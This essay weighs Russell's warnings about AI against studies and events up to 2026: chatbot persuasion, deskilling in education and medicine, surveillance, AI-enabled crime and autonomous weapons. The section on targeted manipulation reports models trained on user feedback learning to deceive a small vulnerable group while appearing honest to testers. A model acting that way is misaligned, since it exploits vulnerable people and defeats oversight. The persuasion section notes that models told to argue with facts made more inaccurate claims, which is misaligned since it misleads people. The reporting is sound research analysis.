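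So the order of posts can change opinions, at least a little. But none of these experiments measured whether anyone's clicks became more predictable, as Russell's explanation requires. Opinions on X also shifted in only one political direction, whereas Russell's mechanism should push left-wing users further left. Nor did dislike of the other party rise measurably. There is still almost as little evidence for his sentence about fascism and the end of NATO as there was in 2019.

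### Tailoring an argument to its target

Chatbots can write arguments themselves, whereas social media feeds choose among things other people wrote. This makes chatbots closer to the propaganda Russell describes, in which software tailors messages to a person and learns from the response.

The best-known evidence that tailoring makes arguments more persuasive comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). They had 820 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received personal information about the participant. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher against GPT-4 with that information than against a human without it. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

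An 81.7% rise in the odds means a smaller rise in the share of people persuaded. If 30% of people would have moved towards a human opponent's view, the odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.7% gives 0.78, which corresponds to about 44% of people. The effect of personalisation alone is even less certain. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests that the personal information raised GPT-4's odds by about half, but with only 150 debates in each condition, the true effect could be anything from almost no change to more than doubling the odds.

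*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations in which the model tried to persuade them lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers also varied many features of the chatbot.

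| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using a later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts belief change (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Training with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
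| Picking each reply in the same way (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 |

Personalisation had the least effect. The researchers tried three methods, ranging from putting the person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions to training the model on age, gender, party and other details. None added as much as one point. On this evidence, Russell worried too much about tailoring, at least of this kind.

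There are two reasons not to dismiss it altogether. First, people say what they think in a conversation, so even the chatbot without a profile could answer their particular objections. The comparison therefore measures only what the profile added. Second, a platform has far more information about its users than nine background facts and a paragraph of opinion. An experiment that gave a model ten years of somebody's messages might produce a different result.

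Learning from people's responses works better. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen candidates and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is fairly close to the software Russell describes, which learns from people's reactions, although the chatbot learned from other people's conversations as well as the one in progress. The method raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a leading commercial model from the previous summer. Anyone with modest resources could presumably do the same.

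People were persuaded mostly by the quantity of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the more claims a model made, the more of them tended to be wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But when they told another model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than before. This is a problem for Russell's proposed right to mental security, because removing every false claim might leave most of the persuasion in place.

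The most persuasive combination the researchers could identify would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Those effects are large for a chat with a stranger, but the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics, and it is unclear how many people would sit through such a conversation in their own time. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four. Russell worries about hundreds of nudges a day, and a study of one or two conversations can't show whether their effects add up or whether people learn to ignore them. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so these figures may be too low for newer ones.

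### The few who are easy to manipulate

Hackenburg and colleagues' average gain of 0.43 points could mean that personalisation helped slightly with everybody, or that it moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest. There is no particular reason to believe the second explanation, but a different experiment shows that software can learn to behave that way.

Micah Carroll, who had simulated recommenders with Russell, later studied chatbots with Marcus Williams. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), they used reinforcement learning to train language models on the reactions of simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs up and thumbs down. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and manipulate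 them while treating everyone else properly.

A hypothetical example shows why training would produce this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give a manipulative answer a thumbs up 90% of the time, and the other 980 do so 10% of the time. Everyone gives an honest answer a thumbs up half the time.

- honest with everyone: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 thumbs up
- manipulative with everyone: 20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.1 = 116
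- manipulative only with the vulnerable: 20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.5 = 508

Targeting scores higher, but only by 8 in 500. A company watching its average rating would see almost no difference, and a tester who wasn't one of the 20 would meet a decent chatbot. The simulated feeds of Kasirzadeh and Evans had the same problem.

This experiment comes closer than any other to the unplanned manipulation Russell describes on page 8, but it is also the least realistic of the experiments on persuasion, because its users were simulated. It is not known how many real people resemble the 20, or how often commercial training has this result. Williams and Carroll found that extra safety training and a second model that screens the answers helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

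### Learning with the answers at hand

Russell's other claim is that people who rely on machines can lose the ability to do things for themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this on about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students practised with a chatbot that would give answers, some with a version that offered only guidance, and some without AI. Students with the first chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without AI, but then did 17% worse than them on an exam taken without AI. Students with the guided version did far better than either group in practice, and about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

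The students took the exam in the same session, so they had failed to learn something new rather than lost mathematics they already knew. Most experiments on "deskilling" also measure failure to learn, which fits Russell's argument in chapter 10 about people who stop learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among working programmers. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly and gave them two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The paper gives the gap as 17%, and InfoQ (2026) reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, but 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. The AI group didn't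 finish the tasks significantly faster.

The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. The gap also matters for the control problem, because people who supervise a machine's code mainly need to notice when it is wrong.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had one. Shen, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they used the assistant.

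| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, ended by handing over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
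| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people with no AI. But the groups are tiny and nobody assigned people to them, so programmers who ask about concepts may be the ones who would have learned more in any case. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone could avoid the harm by asking better questions.

In two earlier pilot studies described in the same paper, Shen and Tamkin told the comparison group not to use AI. Around a third of that group used it anyway in the first pilot, and around a quarter did in the second, after more explicit warnings.

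The researchers regard an hour with one library as a narrow test. Another programming experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), tested what students remembered of their code. Straight after the task, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line, compared with 48% of those who had used it. When asked again later, 41% of the AI group could recall nothing, against 4% of the others. People remember a line better if they wrote it, so this is weaker evidence about skill than an exam would be.

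### Two and a half years in China

The main evidence on AI use over more than a few sessions comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a study of 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county. The researchers had 30 months of homework and exam results and asked the students when they had started using AI. They then compared the change in each AI user's results after that date with the change among students who never started.

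Homework scores rose by 18% and the time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Within six months, scores on monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Scores fell by 18% on the college entrance exam and by 24% on the high school entrance exam, but these losses took about two years to appear in full. If these findings are right, experiments lasting an afternoon greatly understate the harm.

About 81% of the students who used AI seem to have let it do their homework, judging by their high scores in suspiciously little time. Those who spent as long on homework as students without AI lost very little, much like the programmers who asked about concepts.

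This study was not an experiment, and its effect is suspiciously large, at 1.4 standard deviations on the monthly exams. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects inflates the figure and that half of it, about 0.7, is a fairer comparison, but that is still more than twice what a good tutoring programme usually adds. Some students may have turned to AI because they were already falling behind or losing interest, and the whole decline would then be counted as an effect of AI. The result for two years of use also depends on the very few students who had started by June 2023. ChatGPT was banned in mainland China, and some students used software to get round the ban. These early users may differ from classmates who started in 2025.

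One trend in the data is evidence against Russell's concern about enfeeblement. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, even among the same early users, so students or teachers seem to have been adapting.

### Doctors who already had the skill

A 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that even experienced doctors who learned without AI may lose skill after it is introduced. Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

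If AI caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them. But the study was observational. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been different, or the doctors busier, and there was no comparison group of centres that went without AI throughout. The drop was also surprisingly quick for such experienced doctors. It may reflect attention more than skill, because people used to a machine pointing things out may look less hard. Doctors could probably recover their attention in weeks, but the study did not follow them long enough to find out.

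It remains the only one of these studies in which experts appear to have lost something they had.

### Tutors that refuse to do the work

Bastani's guided chatbot did no measurable harm, and other researchers have gone further and used AI to teach. In 2026, three large randomised trials of AI tutors produced different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers a trial in Sierra Leone, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) covers one in remedial mathematics in Tennessee, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* covers one in courses at a large American university. The effects below are in standard deviations.

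| Place | Who took part | What the tutor was added to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, eight weeks | Lessons that teachers planned and led | +0.26 in mathematics |
| Tennessee | Students in 18 middle schools, two years | Daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in mathematics |
| US university | 2,379 students, 30 instructors | Ordinary courses | −0.37 in final grades |

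In Sierra Leone, pairs of students shared a device and worked through questions their teacher had prepared, then discussed them as a class. Only 5% of their conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer. The gain is encouraging but imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. It went mostly to students who were already good at mathematics. By the trial's figures, a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one equally far below gained 0.06. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm set the exams. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where the researchers registered their plan, only 1,423 students are in the group with complete results.

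The students in Tennessee had a tutor called Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of supplying answers. Nearly all of them tried it but used it little afterwards. The median student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and few messages contained a question about mathematics or a step of reasoning. The gains were about the same as those Khan Academy's exercises produce without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the founder, Khan, emphasizes a higher figure of 0.14, the estimate for a full year of active participation. That figure is fair for the programme, but it doesn't measure how much the AI contributed.

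The university result looks most like enfeeblement. Students with the tutor participated much less in the course's online activities, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the estimated loss in grades was greater for students whose parents had not been to college. Apparently the tutor replaced other studying but was not as good. However, the −0.37 estimate compares sections of the same course. The estimate across all courses was −0.29 and statistically weaker, and instructors' grades are a rougher measure than a common exam.

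Smaller or more specialised trials mostly favour the AI tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 in British science classes, though 31% of students missed the final test, more of them from the comparison group. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) contradicts the bad university result fairly directly. Its tools included AI coaches, used in 19 classes, that guided students' reasoning without giving away the answer.

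The most likely explanation for the disagreement is how structured students' use of the tutor is. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) reached this view in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* after an experiment in which the most promising results came from building AI help into exercises that students had to master before moving on. The tutor tends to help when a teacher or a program decides when students use it, but students who decide for themselves may ignore it or use it instead of studying.

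For Russell this is a mixed result. Khanmigo declines to help in the way he hopes machines will, like a parent who won't tie a child's shoelaces, and children responded by not talking to it. The Chinese students had tools that would do the work for them, and four-fifths of the users seem to have let the tools do it. A good tutor shows that AI need not weaken anyone, but it can't compete for long with a tool that does the homework. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* likewise concludes from the Chinese data that unguided use "could swamp the gains from our controlled applications".

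### From an exam to several generations

Russell fears a civilisation whose people no longer understand how it works. A bad exam result is a long way from that, and not only because such a loss would take longer to develop.

How much skill is lost over generations depends first on whether the losses compound. Suppose that AI makes every generation learn 17% less, as in the Turkish exam. If each generation learns from books and machines that still contain everything, every generation reaches 83% of the old level. If each generation can learn only what the previous one knew, the level falls to 83%, 69%, 57% and then 47% after four generations. Learning mathematics from a textbook is more like the first case, while learning surgery by standing next to a surgeon is more like the second. None of these studies followed participants long enough for them to become teachers, so none tested whether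 losses compound.

It also depends on who loses the skill. A country needs only some people to understand its power grid, but they must understand it very well. Suppose skill follows a bell curve among ten million workers and the grid needs people at least two standard deviations above the average. About 228,000 workers qualify. If everyone's skill falls by 0.74 standard deviations, the gap in the programming experiment, only about 31,000 still qualify. So a moderate average loss could remove most of the experts. But if the most committed learners use AI to ask about concepts, as the seven programmers did, the number of experts might hardly change. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. High achievers lost more than other students in China but gained more in Sierra Leone.

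The largest gap is that everyone in these studies still had a practical reason to learn, whereas Russell's tragedy of the commons begins once people have none. The Chinese students faced an exam that would decide whether they went to college, and most of those who used AI appear to have had it do their homework anyway. That looks like the short-sightedness Russell complains of, and it suggests that keeping the exams would not be enough. But it doesn't show what would happen if no employer cared about the results and so nobody set exams.

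In a better study, hospitals could randomise whether trainee doctors start using AI on their first day or after two years. Researchers would test all of them every year, both on how well they work without AI and on whether they notice its mistakes. After five years, they could take the AI away for a month and see how quickly people recover, which would separate lost skill from lost attention. After ten years, some trainees would be teaching, and researchers could compare their students. To learn about motive, researchers could track skills that a licensing body has stopped requiring and compare them with similar skills it still requires.

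Such a trial would have to be large. The Sierra Leone trial had 48 classrooms and a margin of error of about 0.23 standard deviations. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many classrooms, and hospitals are harder to recruit than schools. The trial would also need a comparison group that avoids AI for years, and many paid volunteers in Shen and Tamkin's pilots wouldn't avoid it for an hour. Researchers may have to give everyone AI and randomise whether it gives them answers or asks them questions.

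## What systems in use show about surveillance, crime and weapons

Researchers cannot run randomised trials of secret policing or war, so evidence about misuse comes mostly from parties with a reason to slant it, such as governments, campaigners, manufacturers and AI companies describing their own customers. But AI is already used in surveillance, crime and weapons, so some of the harm can be counted.

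### Watching protesters in China

The best statistical test of whether AI surveillance helps a regime is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and compared them with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local authorities bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

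It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. Suppose fine weather raises the number of protests from 10 to 14 in a place with little facial recognition, but only from 10 to 11 in a place with a lot. The technology may then have prevented about three protests. They found this pattern in the real data, even after allowing for differences in wealth.

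The study supports Russell, though not conclusively. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate the effect on unrest directly. A police force that buys cameras may also be getting stricter in other ways, and newspapers may report fewer protests in places under tight control. Beraja and colleagues also found that firms with these contracts produced about 49% more software products over the next two years. If that is right, a government that buys surveillance also helps the industry develop better surveillance to sell it later.

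Protests against China's Covid restrictions broke out in many cities in November 2022, despite the country's surveillance cameras. According to *The New York Times*, police then used phone records and facial recognition to find people who had taken part, including some who had covered their faces. The technology was apparently more effective at identifying these protesters afterwards than at deterring them. Identification may matter more in the long run, because people who expect a visit from the police have a reason to stay at home next time.

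### What social credit turned out to be

China has no national score for its citizens. The popular picture of Chinese social credit, in which an algorithm scores everyone, resembles Russell's example of an official who gives citizens points for good behaviour. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report for the research institute MERICS, Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee found that companies were by far the most common target of the policy documents, and that only about a tenth of the documents were aimed at individuals. Much of the system consists of ordinary regulatory records that agencies share, and it uses very little AI.

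The punishments are real, however. Chinese courts keep a blacklist of people who have not obeyed judgments, usually by failing to pay a debt, and people on it can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets. The Associated Press, citing a Chinese government report, said that attempts to buy air tickets were blocked 17.5 million times in 2018. Enforcing the ban requires only a list of names and a check when someone buys a ticket.

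A few towns tried something close to Russell's example. Residents of Rongcheng, on China's east coast, started with 1,000 points, gained some for volunteering and lost some for traffic offences. But in late 2020 the central government told local authorities not to punish people without a legal basis, which limited such experiments. China has relied far more on cameras and police than on points for good deeds, so Russell's arguments against scoring virtue have hardly been tested.

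### Newer monitoring

In March 2025 UN investigators described how Iran enforces its rule that women cover their hair. Police and approved members of the public could report a woman in a vehicle through an app called Nazer by entering the place, time and number plate. The owner then received a text message threatening to impound the vehicle. The investigators also described drones over Tehran and facial recognition at a university entrance. Iran had not let them into the country, so they relied on witnesses and documents, but the app's existence is not in serious doubt.

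Nazer makes informing quicker and automates what happens next, but it still relies on people to inform, whereas Russell expected software to do the work of the Stasi's informants. It also hasn't produced obedience, since many women in Tehran were going bareheaded in 2025 despite the risk.

Evidence on the newest language models is thinner. In an October 2025 report on misuse of its products, OpenAI described a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who asked for help with a proposal for a warning system. The system would compare travel bookings with police records to flag journeys by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and other people considered high-risk. The request is good evidence that officials want such a tool, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone built it.

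Democracies have begun doing this too. Axios, citing senior officials, reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas whose visas it could cancel. Because senior officials described the plan, the intention is fairly certain. The number of people the software wrongly flagged is not public. Staff could have read the accounts by hand, but the department might not have bothered because of the expense. Russell's argument is about AI reducing this kind of expense.

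### Crime with less labour

In chapter 10 Russell says the world is already losing to cybercrime, and he cites an estimate of more than two billion victims and an annual cost of about $600 billion. The cost figure comes from a 2018 report by the security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. It is rough because many victims never report their losses, and it predates attacks by AI agents.

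By late 2026 such attacks were common enough that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a warning. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen the rise since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI agent carry out the steps of a break-in. Security professionals had designed these frameworks to test their clients' defences, but attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC was most worried about Artex, a framework reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

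The phrase "marked rise" gives no figure to compare with $600 billion, and part of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI. But the NCSC deals with incidents directly and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies were also tracking a rise.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This fits Russell's account of surveillance, in which the machine doesn't need to be especially capable as long as it is cheap. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $10,000, so that the average attempt earns $10. An attempt that takes $20 of somebody's time loses money, but if an agent does it for $2, the criminal makes an average profit of $8 and can make as many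 attempts as there are targets. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but not their goals.

The automated blackmail Russell describes in chapter 4 has now happened in a recognisable form. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent chose which data to steal, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the threatening notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic could read the criminal's sessions, so its report is good evidence of what the agent did but weaker evidence of how many victims paid. Russell expected a blackmail program to learn from how much money it took in, but this agent didn't need to because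 it could read the victims' accounts.

Deepfakes have also done more damage than Scott Alexander could find in January 2020. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. Arup later confirmed the fraud. Alexander's comparison with forged memos fits this case poorly, because the employee reportedly distrusted the written request but was reassured by seeing familiar faces.

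### Influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

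The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

Those comments resembled the bot armies of chapter 4 more than anything else in either campaign, and they were the least successful part. The parts that had some success depended on an office, a staff and editors willing to print an article, as propaganda did before AI. An official denial shows that a claim became a nuisance, not that many people believed it, so even the Russian success may have been small. The large effects in the persuasion experiments came from long conversations, and few people give a stranger's comment that much attention.

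OpenAI has an interest in looking vigilant, and it sees only what happens on its own service, so its reports would miss an operator using a downloaded model. The campaigns it catches may also be the clumsier ones. Its reports are therefore decent evidence about two operations but very weak evidence of how many others there are.

### Weapons that choose

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down Khalifa Haftar's troops a year earlier, as they retreated from forces of the Tripoli government. The panel said these weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target, and could attack without a data link to their operator.

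The panel described what the weapons were programmed to do. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 had picked its own target in that battle, or that one had killed anybody, though newspapers soon announced the first killing by a killer robot. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, was more cautious in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where his article was titled *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly*. The manufacturer's chief executive then said that the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, although the company had earlier advertised the drone's machine-learning abilities. Someone watching a strike from the ground couldn't tell whether the drone or an operator had chosen the target, so the question will probably stay open.

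Evidence from Ukraine is much better, but most of it concerns a more limited kind of autonomy. A pilot flies a small drone by video, picks a target and locks on to it. Software then steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of almost seven. Choussat expected this when he warned that defences based on jamming would lose much of their value.

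Such a drone isn't an autonomous weapon in Russell's sense, because a person has chosen the target, but once the link is gone it completes the attack and nobody can call it off. If a drone already has cameras, recognition software and automatic steering, an army could let it choose targets too by changing the software. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had done this on a small scale, attacking vehicles and other military equipment without a person's approval. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

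Coordinated groups of drones have also been used in war since 2022, when Höpflinger wrote that nobody had coordinated a military swarm outside a laboratory. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A typical group had one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, which set the timing of each strike between themselves. People still chose the target area and authorised the attack.

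### Weapons that recommend

The AI systems with the most deaths attributed to them are decision-support systems. They propose targets but don't fire weapons, and a person makes the decision, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover them.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described one of them, Lavender, in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found that about 10% were mistakes, but approved using the lists anyway. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

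The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examine every target independently. Abraham's sources are anonymous, but all six gave specific accounts. The army has not released records showing how long its analysts took to examine each target.

If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list (10%), though the army did not attack everyone listed. Checking all the names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than 12,000 hours, which 50 analysts could do in about six weeks. An army with Israel's resources could have done the slower check. Lavender found the names and officers approved them with little work, so Russell's worry about scale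 applies here almost as well as it would to an autonomous weapon.

The United States used a decision-support system on a larger scale in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

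Accounts of the cause differ. Newsweek describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Both accounts could be true. If the record for the building was out of date, Maven may have processed it as designed, and a careful reviewer would have been misled by it too. The software would then not be at fault in a narrow sense, but the decision to attack so fast that there was little time to get a new photograph or listen to a warning would still be open to criticism. Armies bombed schools by mistake long before AI, so this strike alone can't show that Maven made such errors more likely. To find out, investigators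 would have to compare the error rate across all the targets with the rate in earlier, slower campaigns, and nobody has published those numbers.

According to the available accounts, people approved the targets at Minab, so a rule requiring a human to make the final decision would have changed nothing. Minab therefore doesn't support the case for a ban in the way campaigners might hope.

### Whether the film has come true

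No attack on the scale of those in *Slaughterbots* is known to have taken place. Even campaigners cited in the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed.

Parts of what the film depicts have happened, but not together. Russian drone pilots around the Ukrainian city of Kherson have hunted individual civilians in the street, on bicycles and in ambulances. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that they had killed almost 150 people since the previous July, and called the killings crimes against humanity. As in the film, the drones were small, cheap and aimed at particular people, but each had a pilot watching through its camera. The number of pilots limited the killing, but their consciences evidently did not limit it much.

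Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 came closest to the film's use of surprise. Ukraine's security service hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them near the runways. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and as many operators. That was a large attack by the standards of 2018, when Scharre and Russell were having their argument and 13 drones over Syria made the news. But a state spent a year and a half preparing it, and the targets were bomber aircraft.

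The largest numbers come from long-range drones, which mostly fly to preset coordinates. On the night of 7 September 2025 Russia launched 810 drones at Ukraine, including decoys, and the Ukrainian air force said it stopped 747, or 92%. At least four people died. If each drone that got through had killed someone, as in the film, there would have been about 63 deaths from the drones alone. The high interception rate and the lower death toll both support Scharre's view that defences would be better than the film assumed. However, these drones are big, slow and noisy, and the defenders had had three years of practice.

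Some existing weapons are made in large numbers, some are small and some can single out individual victims, but none combines all three. The only thing missing is software that can reliably find people without a pilot on a large scale, and evidence from Ukraine tends to support Russell on this point. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have strong reasons to use fewer pilots, and they are adding autonomy to drones that they already buy by the million. Scharre's doubts about whether terrorists could obtain such weapons have held up better so far.

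### Three years of votes

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. In 2023 they told their expert group to draft the elements of an agreement, without saying whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, has revised a draft at successive sessions since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 countries with that view.

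Meanwhile the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has voted on the subject every year. Each resolution goes first to a committee of all the members, then to the full Assembly.

| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The General Assembly's voting figures come from its official records, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and the 2024 and 2025 resolutions of the same name. The First Committee's figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and, for the later years, from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), both by the campaign coalition Stop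 Killer Robots. Much of the change in the totals comes from delegations missing a vote, so comparing one year's committee vote with another year's Assembly vote does not reliably show a trend.

Which countries vote against or abstain matters more than the totals, because most of the countries that build or use these weapons in quantity are outside the majority. In 2023 the United States voted in favour, while Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) lists Russia, India, Belarus and Mali as voting against. In 2024 the opponents were Belarus, North Korea and Russia, and those abstaining included China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). In 2025 the United States and Israel joined the opponents.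 The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that China and Türkiye, the maker of the Kargu-2, abstained again.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also turned against a resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one the year before. The U.S. delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Russell met a different objection from the British in 2016, who said that nobody could define autonomous weapons.

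That older objection was already much weaker by then. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed in Geneva on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Russell had written seven years earlier as if the UN already had a definition.

### The review conference

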